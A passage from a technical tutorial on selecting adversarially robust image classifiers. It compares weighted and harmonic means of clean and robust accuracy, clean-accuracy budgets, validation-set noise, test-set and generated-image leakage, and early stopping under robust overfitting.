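The choice of attack has a much larger effect on the value of λ at which the two models tie. Under PGD-10, GAT has 54.91% accuracy and the weight-averaged model has 55.05%, a gap of 0.14 points, so the tie falls from λ = 0.33 to 0.05. GAT then also has the higher harmonic mean, at 66.75 against 65.99. At λ = 0.2, the rule selects the weight-averaged model if the validation images are attacked with AutoAttack, and GAT if they are attacked with PGD-10. The weight and the attack therefore need to be chosen together.

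### Where the equal mean rewards a weak defence

An undefended network can have a higher equal mean than a defended one. Zhao and colleagues' undefended MobileNet-v2 had 74.86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0% under AutoAttack, for an equal mean of 37.4. The regular run in Li and colleagues' pair of TRADES runs had 53.63% and 20.27%, for an equal mean of 36.95. This comparison only illustrates the formula, because Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a different recipe.

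The same thing happens within Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, where the network is the same. On Tiny-ImageNet, their undefended MobileNet-v2 had 62.09% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for an equal mean of 31.05. Three of the nine defences they tested had a lower equal mean, including TRADES, which had 43.81% clean and 12.82% robust accuracy, for a mean of 28.32.

The arithmetic is correct. Those two models tie at λ = 0.41, so the undefended network would label more images correctly unless an attacker altered more than about 59% of them. But people train adversarially to get protection, so a rule that can select a model with none does not suit their purpose.

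Leaving undefended models out of the search does not solve the problem, because weakly defended ones benefit in the same way. The models with the highest equal and harmonic means in Pan and Yao's results, with clean and AutoAttack accuracy in brackets, are:

| Dataset | Highest equal mean | Highest harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GAT (85.10%, 49.15%) | PGD training with weight averaging (82.36%, 50.49%) |
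| CIFAR-100 | GAT (65.52%, 22.06%) | PGD training with weight averaging (57.62%, 26.90%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSAT (59.82%, 11.94%) | PGD training with weight averaging (48.07%, 19.77%) |

GAT is a sensible choice on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it has the highest equal mean, but 12 of the 21 methods are more robust than GAT. On Tiny-ImageNet the three methods with the highest equal means (SSAT, FGSM-PCO and GAT) are among the four least robust of the 20 methods. SSAT's AutoAttack accuracy there is about 8 points below the best.

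An equally weighted mean of clean and adversarial accuracy depends more on whichever accuracy varies more between methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy spans 33 points across methods and AutoAttack accuracy fewer than 10, so clean accuracy mostly determines the ranking. Robust accuracies tend to be lower and closer together on harder datasets, which brings the ranking closer to one based on clean accuracy alone.

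### What the harmonic mean does instead

Devaguptapu and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean because it reflects extreme differences between the two accuracies better than the arithmetic mean does. Their CIFAR-10 results include a network with 97.92% clean accuracy, the highest of the ten they tested, and 3.22% under PGD. Its equal mean is 50.57, but its harmonic mean is only 6.23. Takahashi and colleagues give a similar reason, that the harmonic mean penalises models that give up robustness to inflate their clean accuracy. (Devaguptapu and colleagues' attack seems to have been weak. It left an undefended ResNet-18 with 24.27% accuracy, where Zhao and colleagues measured 0% under PGD at the same budget of 8/255. So their individual scores deserve little trust.)

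The harmonic mean H of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R is at most 2R, because H = R × 2C/(C + R) and 2C/(C + R) is at most 2. An undefended network with R = 0 therefore scores 0 whatever its clean accuracy. When robust accuracy is low for every candidate, ranking by the harmonic mean comes close to ranking by robust accuracy.

What the harmonic mean lacks is a fixed exchange rate between the two accuracies. Its derivatives are

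$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial C}=\frac{2R^2}{(C+R)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial R}=\frac{2C^2}{(C+R)^2}$$

so one point of robust accuracy is worth (C/R)² points of clean accuracy. For a model like GAT on CIFAR-10, that is (85.10/49.15)², or about 3.0 points. For the weight-averaged model on Tiny-ImageNet, it is about 5.9 points. A weighted mean would give the same exchange rates at λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.14, which correspond to attacks on 75% and 86% of inputs. Nothing about the attacker differs between the two datasets. The implied attack rate changes only because Tiny-ImageNet is harder, so the harmonic mean cannot stand for any particular belief about how often attacks occur.

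Devaguptapu and colleagues also give a weighted version for users who care more about one accuracy than the other. With k for their weight (which they call β, though it has nothing to do with the β in TRADES), it is

$$H_k=\frac{(1+k^2)\,CR}{k^2C+R}$$

A large k brings the score close to robust accuracy (R), and a small k brings it close to clean accuracy (C). One point of robust accuracy is worth about k²(C/R)² points of clean accuracy, so the exchange rate still depends on how accurate the models are.

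The equal mean and the harmonic mean often rank published methods differently, especially when the methods' scores are close. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 12 methods on CIFAR-10, their own method comes first by both means. But KD+SWA (84.06% clean accuracy, 49.82% AutoAttack accuracy) is second by the equal mean and fourth by the harmonic mean, and for RPAT (82.27% clean, 50.75% AutoAttack) these ranks are swapped.

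Sometimes the disagreement affects the winner. Gowda and colleagues compared their method, CURE, with earlier ones on a large network, WideResNet-34-10. With AutoAttack accuracy as R, CURE has the highest sum of the two accuracies, which gives the same ranking as the equal mean. By the harmonic mean it comes behind two other methods, with 65.19 against 65.79 for the leader, LAS-AT. With a different attack, due to Carlini and Wagner, CURE leads by the harmonic mean as well, at 67.60 to 67.19, and this is the comparison in the paper's main results. (The appendix has the AutoAttack version, so readers can see both.)

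In Zhao and colleagues' results, the choice of rule decides which method ranks higher. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their method has 88.20% clean and 47.44% AutoAttack accuracy, while an earlier method, RSLAD, has 83.99% and 50.98%. Their method leads by 0.33 points on the equal mean, which they used to select checkpoints, but trails by 1.75 points on the harmonic mean. The two methods tie when the weight on clean accuracy is λ = 0.46, so a small shift from equal weights towards robust accuracy reverses the order.

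Neither mean corrects for an overestimated robust accuracy. In Li and colleagues' TRADES runs with gradient masking, the harmonic mean of clean and PGD-10 accuracy would still be higher for β = 1 (39.5) than for β = 6 (38.5).

### Selecting within a clean-accuracy budget

A clean-accuracy budget suits someone who knows how much performance on ordinary inputs they can accept losing but doesn't know how often attacks will occur. Kira and colleagues (November 2026) applied one to visual place recognition, in which a system works out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar images in a database of known locations. Because this is a retrieval task, the equivalent of classification accuracy is the share of photographs for which the top result shows the right place. The attacker can alter the photograph but not the database.

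They further trained two existing networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ, on attacked images. Every three epochs they evaluated the current weights on 2,000 validation photographs without an attack, under a 10-step attack at 2/255, and under a 10-step attack at 4/255. The robust score is the mean of the two attacked results. The rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust score among those that lose at most 5 points of clean accuracy compared with the original network. If no checkpoint qualifies, it keeps the original network.

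Kira and colleagues fixed the 5-point limit before any experiment. They placed it well above the variation from further training on clean images alone and below the losses of about 15 to 26 points that earlier defences for image retrieval had reported. Their own method, ARAFT, adds a penalty that keeps the network's internal description of an attacked photograph close to the original network's description of the clean one. They compared it with plain adversarial training, which uses the same attack and schedule without this penalty and with a slightly different ranking loss:

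| | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | BoQ, plain | BoQ, ARAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss after three epochs | 9.5 points | 2.2 points | 6.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Best robust score within a 5-point budget | No checkpoint | 47.3 | No checkpoint | 55.3 |
| Best robust score within a 10-point budget | 21.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Best robust score without a limit | 56.1 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

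Plain adversarial training exceeded the 5-point limit at every evaluation. A 10-point limit allows some of its checkpoints, but they are about half as robust as ARAFT's best, which lost less than 5 points of clean accuracy. (Kira and colleagues write "less than half", which is true for SuperVLAD, at 46%, but not for BoQ, at 52%.) Plain adversarial training becomes more robust than ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points of clean accuracy on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ.

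They also used the budget to choose settings. In short trial runs, they scored each setting by the robust score of its best checkpoint among those that lost at most 5 points of clean accuracy. Freezing four or eight blocks of the network lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 to 3 points, but the robust score was 0.15 or less. Training every block lowered clean accuracy by 4.25 points and gave a robust score of 35.4. Choosing the smallest drop in clean accuracy would therefore have selected a model with almost no robustness. Under the budget rule, all drops up to 5 points are equally acceptable, so only robustness determines the choice among them.

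A weighted mean could have led to a different conclusion. Averaged over Kira and colleagues' four test sets, the SuperVLAD network trained with ARAFT had 71.9% clean accuracy and 22.8% accuracy under attack at 4/255. The most robust checkpoint from plain adversarial training had 61.7% and 32.0%. The two tie when λ, the weight on clean accuracy, is 0.47, and plain adversarial training scores higher below that. The original network had 84.2% and 0%, and it scores higher than ARAFT once λ exceeds about 0.65. At 2/255, ARAFT and plain adversarial training were almost equally robust, so ARAFT's higher clean accuracy makes it the better choice of the two for practically any λ.

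A budget can also select models that no weighted mean would. On CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao's results put five methods on the Pareto frontier, but only three have the highest weighted mean for some λ: SSAT above 0.72, GAT between 0.38 and 0.72, and PGD training with weight averaging below 0.38. FGSM-MEP-CS, with 59.60% clean and 24.86% AutoAttack accuracy, lies between GAT and the weight-averaged model but below the line that joins them. Even at λ = 0.38, its most favourable weight, its weighted mean is half a point below theirs. It is still the best choice for someone who needs at least 59% clean accuracy, because the weight-averaged model falls short of that requirement and GAT is almost 3 points less robust.

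The weakness of a budget is its sharp edge. A model that loses 4.9 points qualifies and one that loses 5.1 does not, even if it is far more robust. In one of Kira and colleagues' runs, the most robust checkpoint lay 0.4 points outside the limit. The reference C₀ matters for the same reason. Hou and Liu's undefended ResNet-18 had 95.09% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. If one takes that as the reference for Pan and Yao's models, a 10-point budget requires 85.09%, which GAT meets by 0.01 points. With a 5-point budget, none of the 21 methods would qualify. (The two studies used different training recipes, so these figures only illustrate the rule.)

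A limit that suits one task can therefore be impossible to meet on another. Bunzel found an average loss of about 8 points on CIFAR-10, which would exceed a 5-point limit. If a search with a 5-point limit returns no defended model, that is a valid result, and it means the available methods lost more accuracy than the user was willing to accept. Raising the limit afterwards may be reasonable, but it should be reported as a new decision.

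The budget also holds only for the validation data. ARAFT reduced clean accuracy on the validation photographs by 4.6 points for SuperVLAD and 4.7 for BoQ, but on the test sets the loss ranged from 1.6 to almost 24 points. It was smallest on Pitts30k, a set of city photographs, and largest on two sets with strong changes of season and lighting. On a test set from the same source as the validation data but from other cities, both networks lost 9.4 points. Robustness was not the only cause, since a SuperVLAD network that Kira and colleagues trained further without any attacks lost 6.5 points on one of the two sets with the largest losses. They advise users to measure the loss of clean accuracy on data from their own application. A weighted mean has the same problem, but it is less visible because a mean sets no limit on the loss that the test data could exceed.

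The place-recognition results come from networks trained first on clean data and then adversarially. Kira and colleagues ran BoQ with only one seed. They checked SuperVLAD for gradient masking with longer attacks, more restarts and a very large perturbation budget, and found no sign of it, but they did not run a gradient-free attack. The exact losses may not carry over to image classifiers, but the selection rule needs only a clean and a robust score for each checkpoint.

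### Fixing the rule first and publishing the whole curve

Anyone who has already seen the results can usually find a rule that favours the model they prefer. In the CIFAR-10 example, each of the three models scores highest for some λ. A researcher proposing a new method can also choose between the equal mean and the harmonic mean, and between several attacks. Even a researcher acting in good faith will tend to overstate the method's advantage if they try a few reasonable scores and report the most encouraging one.

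Fixing λ or the budget before the search removes that freedom. It also makes people consider attack rates and the harm from errors before results can bias them. An automated search, such as one that minimises a mean of clean and robust error, needs its formula from the start. Without a fixed rule, tiny differences can determine which setting is chosen. When Takahashi and colleagues compared their two regularisation settings, the harmonic means under AutoAttack differed by less than 0.3 points for every method, and which setting scored higher depended partly on the attack.

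The argument for publishing the whole trade-off curve is that users have different needs. A bank that expects constant attacks and a photo app that expects hardly any should not use the same λ, and neither can work out its own best choice from a single combined score. For example, two of Sournac and colleagues' baselines, trained with the same type of data augmentation, have almost the same equally weighted mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, but for most users one of them would clearly be the better model. TRADES-EMFF has a mean of 69.42, with 87.04% clean and 51.81% AutoAttack accuracy, while IKL-AT has a mean of 69.26, with 82.67% and 55.85%.

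A curve also shows how far a conclusion depends on the chosen limit. Kira and colleagues plot the loss in clean performance and the robust score of every checkpoint they evaluated, and draw a line through the highest robust score within each loss. The curve shows that plain adversarial training does work for place recognition, at about three times the loss in clean performance, and eventually becomes the more robust method. The 5-point result alone does not show this. ARAFT's advantage persists up to a loss of about 13 points, so it does not depend on a limit of exactly 5.

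Publishing the curve takes almost no extra work, since the validation procedure already records both accuracies for every checkpoint. However, the frontier looks somewhat better than it should, because chance inflates the best scores among many. Being on the frontier is also only weak evidence that a model is a good choice. A network with no defence is normally on it because nothing beats its clean accuracy, and on Tiny-ImageNet LIET is on it only because of a tiny lead under AutoAttack.

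Researchers can choose models with a limit set in advance and also publish the curve next to the result, as Kira and colleagues did. A reader with a different limit can use the curve to see which method would have suited it, but choosing a model this way is a new selection, so the model's accuracy needs a fresh test.

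## How validation data are held out and how far to trust them

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no validation set, so researchers hold one out from the training images. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, which is 2% of each training set. Gowal and colleagues (2020) used 1,024 images. Wang, Pang and colleagues used the first 1,024 training images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

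Validation images have to be set aside before training. In Wang and colleagues' runs without extra data, the training loss on attacked images approached zero in the last epochs, so the network had practically memorised them. A validation set drawn from those images afterwards would make almost any late checkpoint look robust.

All candidates should also share the same validation split, because otherwise one could score higher just by getting easier images. Taking the first images in the file is a simple way to keep the split the same, but it only works if the file isn't sorted by class. A well-mixed set of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images is enough to estimate overall accuracy but not accuracy on any one class, because it has only about ten images per class.

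### Keeping the test set out of the choice

If someone measures the adversarial accuracy of every checkpoint from a run on the test images and reports the highest, that figure is too high, because the best checkpoint probably scored highest partly by happening to suit those images. No unused images remain to correct the figure. Rice and colleagues describe this as leaking information from the test set.

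Rice and colleagues found that the best published TRADES result on CIFAR-10, 43.4% robust error, relied on using the test set to choose the checkpoint. In their own reproduction, the checkpoint that did best on the test set had 44.1% robust error and the last one had 50.6%. Luck can explain only a small part of that gap, and a proper validation set would also have found a good early checkpoint. Choosing on the test set did more to distort the comparison with other methods, whose checkpoints were not chosen this way. When Rice and colleagues also used the test set to choose a checkpoint for plain PGD training, its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than that of TRADES.

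On some datasets, such as ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, it is easy to select on the test set by accident. Their official test labels are not public, so papers normally report accuracy on the public validation set. Choosing a checkpoint on the "val" folder and then reporting its accuracy on "val" therefore uses the same images for selection and testing. Pan and Yao avoid this by taking their 2,000 validation images from the Tiny-ImageNet training data. Splitting the public validation set in two would also work, but the results would no longer be directly comparable with published ones.

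Some text datasets have no public validation set. For these, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) held out 10% of the training data in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, a study of text classifiers under attacks that misspell words or swap them for similar ones. AG News, a collection of news articles they used, has 120,000 training examples, so 10% would be 12,000. They trained each model for at most 20 epochs and normally kept the checkpoint with the highest clean validation accuracy. For the competing defences that used adversarial training, they chose the checkpoint by adversarial accuracy instead.

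This rule gave the competing methods an advantage in a comparison of robustness. Raman and colleagues' method fine-tunes a language model to fill in a blank added to the text, and its basic version uses no adversarial training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it still had 42.9% accuracy under TextFooler, a word-swapping attack, compared with 39.0% for the best adversarially trained method.

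### How much a small validation set loses

Rice and colleagues tested whether 1,000 held-out images are enough to choose a checkpoint. They took the images from the CIFAR-10 training set, trained an 18-layer network with PGD on the rest, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the held-out images. That checkpoint's robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on that set.

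The difference is about 20 of the 10,000 test images. Some difference was likely, because no checkpoint from the run can do better on the test set than the one chosen for its test result. The validation set may have picked a slightly worse checkpoint, and the 46.7% is slightly optimistic because that checkpoint was chosen on the test set. Neither effect seems to have been large in this run. The validation error also followed the test error closely throughout training, so the small validation set was good enough to show when robustness peaked.

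This result is reassuring about choosing one checkpoint from one run, but it comes from one network trained once on one dataset. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and make similar errors, which limits how much their measured accuracies can differ by chance. A search over many settings and seeds produces many networks that differ much more, so chance is more likely to inflate the best score. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when many groups compare their methods on the same 10,000 test images for years.

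### Sampling noise

Validation accuracy is an estimate of the accuracy A that the same attack would leave on an unlimited supply of similar images. With n images, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points in each direction. With the full 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.5 points.

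If each checkpoint had its own 1,000 images, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of 2.2 points. When both face the same images, much of the noise cancels out. An unusually hard image that defeats both checkpoints lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. Only the images on which the checkpoints disagree matter. If those are a share q of all images and the accuracies differ by d,

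$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat A_1-\hat A_2)=\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 images, only one of two checkpoints is correct. The standard error of the difference in their accuracies is then about 1.0 percentage point. If the first checkpoint is correct on 55 of those images and the second on the other 45, the first leads by one point, but 100 fair coin tosses would often split at least that unevenly. If the checkpoints differ on only 4% of images, which is plausible for neighbouring checkpoints, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

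Random seeds usually make less difference than this. Gowal and colleagues trained the same network ten times and measured 50.80% robust test accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. A later study, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), again kept the better of two models per setting and found that the two differed by about 0.12 points of robust test accuracy on average. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the images, a validation set of 1,024 images would pick the better one only about 55% of the time. The second run is still useful if the first fails badly, but choosing between two successful runs this way is only slightly better than choosing at random.

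### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest of several noisy scores tends to belong to a candidate whose noise was positive. Imagine K candidates with exactly the same true accuracy. One of them will still come first on the validation set, and its lead will be pure luck. If every pair disagrees on a share q of the images, the winner's score is too high by roughly

$$m_K\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

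where m_K is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.75 for K = 200. With q = 10% and n = 1,000, the winner's score would be about 1.1 points too high among 10 candidates and 1.9 points too high among 200.

Real candidates differ in quality, which usually makes the bias smaller because only those near the top could be selected. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, perhaps ten checkpoints were close to the peak. If each pair of them disagreed on 4% of the 10,000 test images, the formula gives 0.2 points, about what they observed. For 36 equally good networks from different training runs, with each pair disagreeing on 10% of the images, it gives 0.5 points even on 10,000 images. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the two methods with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 are only 0.4 points apart. Choosing the best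 result of a large search on the test set could therefore inflate the reported accuracy by as much as many new methods improve it.

The bias does not mean that the choice was wrong, since the winner may well be the best candidate.

### A guarantee for many candidates

It is also possible to limit the error for all candidates at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, covers averages of independent values between 0 and 1. Each validation image contributes 1 if the network withstands the attack and 0 if not, so for one candidate and any margin t,

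$$P\big(|\hat A-A|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With K candidates, the chance that at least one of them is off by t or more is at most the sum of the individual chances, or 2K times the exponential. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

$$2K e^{-2nt^2}=\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every validation accuracy is then within t of the true accuracy. For K = 200 checkpoints, n = 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, ln(8,000) is 8.99 and t is 6.7 points. For 10,000 images, t is 2.1 points. When this holds, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy has a true accuracy at most 2t below that of the best checkpoint, because the former can be overestimated by at most t and the latter underestimated by at most t.

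| Validation images | Standard error of one accuracy of 50% | Standard error of a difference, 10% disagreement | Guarantee t for 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.0 point | 6.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

t depends much less on the number of candidates than on the number of images. At n = 1,000, going from 200 candidates to 3,600 raises t only from 6.7 to 7.7 points. Halving t takes four times as many images. The same guarantee holds for a weighted mean of clean and robust accuracy, because each image still contributes a value between 0 and 1. It doesn't apply directly to the harmonic mean, which is not an average over images.

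A loss of 2t, or 13.4 points, is far more than anyone would expect in practice. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for only a little of the excess. At 50% accuracy, a normal approximation with the same allowance for 200 candidates would give a t of about 5.8 points instead of 6.7. Most of the excess comes from adding up the chances of error as if each candidate could fail separately. Candidates tested on the same images tend to be overestimated or underestimated together, and a shared error does not change their order. The guarantee also has to cover an unlucky draw of images and a candidate far down the ranking, whereas the choice is usually between a few similar checkpoints near the peak. The 0.2-point gap that Rice and colleagues found on 10,000 test images is about a tenth of t for that many images. They note that earlier work on ordinary classifiers also found little overfitting to the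 test set.

The guarantee holds only if the validation images had no influence on which candidates exist. Checkpoints from a run with a fixed schedule meet this condition. If the program uses validation accuracy to lower the learning rate, or to reset the weights as Pan does after a collapse, later checkpoints depend on the validation images. An automated search that uses earlier scores to decide what to train next has the same problem. In these cases, K would have to be the number of candidates the procedure might have produced, which can be vastly larger than the number it did produce.

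A larger validation set reduces the noise but leaves fewer images for training and makes each evaluation slower. Holding out 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, as Brooks and colleagues did, lowers the standard error to 0.7 points but leaves 10% less training data. Running PGD-10 on all 5,000 images would add about 10% to the gradient passes in an epoch of PGD-10 training. One could attack 1,000 of them after each epoch and all 5,000 only for the final candidates.

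### Retraining on all the data

Once the choice is final, the validation images can go back into training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their MNIST network in 2014. The five retrained versions had very similar clean test errors, so retraining gave stable results at least on clean images. Pan and Yao, like Gowal and colleagues, instead keep the chosen checkpoint, so about 2% of the training data is never used for training.

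Retraining reuses the chosen settings but learns new weights, and the best number of epochs can change with the amount of data. Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of computer-generated images added. PGD-40 validation accuracy peaked at epoch 91 without generated images, at epoch 171 with 50,000 and at epoch 395 with 500,000. Robust accuracy may fall after its peak, so stopping at the wrong time can lower it. In the run without generated images, PGD-40 test accuracy ended 9 points below its best.

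Returning 1,000 images to the training set is a much smaller change. If the peak moved in proportion to the number of images, the first step in Wang and colleagues' results (80 epochs for 50,000 images) would imply a shift of less than 2 epochs for 1,000 images and 8 epochs for 5,000. This is a rough guide, since generated images are not equivalent to real ones and the shift also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The risk of stopping at the wrong epoch is greatest when the peak is narrow and the held-out share is large. There is little risk when accuracy peaks at the very end of the schedule, as it did with 500,000 generated images.

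The new run can also end in masked gradients or a collapse even if the first did not, since both can depend on the random seed. After retraining, no held-out images remain to check for this. Attacking some training images would still detect a collapse, but it would not show whether accuracy on new images had started to fall. Anyone who returns to the earlier checkpoint because the retrained network did poorly on the test set has used the test set for validation. For CIFAR-10, retraining adds back only 2% of the data, so keeping the validated checkpoint seems the safer default.

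### Generated images that resemble held-out ones

Generated training images can weaken the separation between training and validation data in a less obvious way. Many recent methods add images from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the generator behind Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images as trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. That keeps the test images out, but Wang and colleagues took their 1,024 validation images from the same training set. The generator therefore probably trained on the validation images, and the classifier, which did not train on them directly, trained on the generator's output. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses between 1 million and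 50 million of the same generated images.

Using a classifier to select generated images may also introduce bias. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest, leaving 1 million. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* used 1 million images without this filter to avoid possible bias from the classifier.

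A generator that copies its training images should produce images closer to them than to test images. Gowal and colleagues checked for this in their 2021 study with 10,000 images from an earlier diffusion model. They looked for each image's nearest neighbour among training, test and other generated images, using the features of another neural network to measure similarity. The nearest neighbour was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%. For images made by blending pairs of training images, the shares were 90.34% and 3.91%. The diffusion model therefore showed no general tendency to copy, but these overall shares cannot rule out a few close copies, and Gowal and colleagues warn that their measure of similarity is inaccurate.

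Leakage that raises every candidate's validation accuracy equally would not change which one is chosen. It could change the choice when candidates train with different amounts of generated images, including none. The most thorough solution is to remove the validation images before training the generator and any classifier that labels or filters its output, which means training a new generator instead of downloading an existing one. An easier check is to compare the final model's validation and test accuracy under the same attack, though with 1,000 validation images only a gap of several points would be distinguishable from sampling noise.

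Test images can also leak through a generator trained on a larger dataset. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so a generator trained on ImageNet may have seen some of the images that researchers use to test Tiny-ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues' classifier reached 23.40% accuracy under AutoAttack with a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet's training set, and 31.30% with one trained on ImageNet. The main reason is probably that the second generator learned from many more real photographs, but the comparison cannot show how much leakage contributed, if at all. Pan and Yao ban all synthetic data from their benchmark, partly because very large amounts may make training and test data harder to keep separate and make robustness look better than it is.

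Generated images are also a poor substitute for real validation images. Gowal and colleagues trained networks only on generated images, then measured their robust accuracy on new images from the same generator and on the real CIFAR-10 test set. Robust accuracy was higher on the generated images, by 5.74 points for a diffusion model and by 51.61 points for BigGAN, an older generator whose images are less varied.

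## Choosing when to stop training

Measuring robustness on held-out images can reveal when it peaks, which is often well before the end of the run. In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as their compute allows, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving or level off. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can fall by several points while robust accuracy on the training images is still rising. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting.

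### One training run

Their main example is a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Training looked normal for the first 100 epochs. Shortly after the first learning rate cut, robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) dropped to 43.2%. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

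Robust overfitting cannot be detected on the training images, because the attack works as well as before and the network does worse only on images it has not trained on. In single-step training, running a stronger attack on the training images can reveal the sudden collapse.

Stopping at a fixed point in the schedule is risky because robust accuracy doesn't always peak soon after the first learning rate cut. On SVHN, robust error began to rise before any cut, probably because that run started with a lower learning rate of 0.01. Gowal and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs with cuts halfway and three quarters of the way through, but their most robust checkpoint came shortly after the second cut.

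Rice and colleagues also tried four smoother ways of lowering the learning rate, but robust overfitting occurred with all of them. The best checkpoint from each was less robust than the best one from the schedule with sudden cuts.

### Which checkpoint clean accuracy would have kept

Rice and colleagues report clean error as well, both for the checkpoint with the lowest robust error and for the end of training. These are their results for PGD training with a per-pixel budget:

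| Dataset and budget | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

"Best" here means most robust, and the end-of-training figures are averages over the last five epochs. On SVHN and both CIFAR datasets, selecting by clean accuracy would have meant choosing the end of training over the most robust checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, that choice raises clean accuracy by half a point but lowers adversarial accuracy by 8.2 points.

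At the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint, the network labelled 29.3% of the test images correctly without the attack but incorrectly with it (43.2 minus 13.9). By the end of training, that share had risen to 38.0%. Clean error hardly changed, so almost all of the new failures were on images that the network still labelled correctly without the attack.

On ImageNet, choosing the checkpoint by clean accuracy would have worked, because clean and robust error rose together. But the training run was unusual. Rice and colleagues started from a published robust model, and its errors swung widely from epoch to epoch as they trained it further (the final robust error has a standard deviation of 8.87 points). Picking the lowest point of such a noisy curve makes the later loss of robust accuracy look larger than it was. The published model had 66.4% robust error before the extra training, and the best checkpoint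 improved on that by less than 4 points.

### The stopping rule

The usual remedy is called early stopping, although the version most researchers use doesn't stop anything early. It trains to the end and then goes back to the best checkpoint:

1. Set the best score so far to minus infinity.
2. Train for one epoch.
3. Measure clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R on the validation images, and log both.
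4. If R is higher than the best score so far, make it the new best score and save a copy of the weights, replacing the previous copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the training schedule ends.
6. Return the saved copy instead of the final weights.

Keeping the best checkpoint so far requires storing only one extra copy of the network. In Rice and colleagues' test, a validation set of 1,000 images was enough to select that checkpoint.

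Training past an apparent peak can be worthwhile because a cut in the learning rate can suddenly improve robustness. A rule that stops the run after, say, ten epochs without improvement could stop it during a flat stretch just before a cut. But continuing can also waste a lot of computation. In one 400-epoch run from Wang and colleagues' 2023 work on generated images, the best checkpoint came at epoch 86. There is little reason to continue once the last cut has passed and robust accuracy has clearly been falling for many epochs.

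Using a combined score changes only step 4, which now compares wC + (1 − w)R instead of R. For epoch t, the two rules select

$$t^*_{\mathrm{rob}}=\arg\max_t R_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad t^*_{w}=\arg\max_t\,\big[\,w\,C_t+(1-w)\,R_t\,\big]$$

where w is the weight on clean accuracy. Anyone who hasn't settled on w before training can save every checkpoint and apply the rule afterwards, because the log contains both accuracies.

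In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the combined score makes almost no difference. The final weights score higher than the most robust checkpoint only if w is above 8.2/(0.5 + 8.2), or about 0.94. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is about 0.83.

More recent results are much less clear-cut. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of the 18-layer network) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with three optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard choice in adversarial training. AdamW scales the update separately for each weight, and Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it changes the matrix about equally in every direction. The last column gives the value of w above which the last checkpoint has the higher combined score:

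| Optimiser | Clean, best | Robust, best | Clean, last | Robust, last | Last wins if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.60% | 45.81% | 82.37% | 41.73% | 0.52 |
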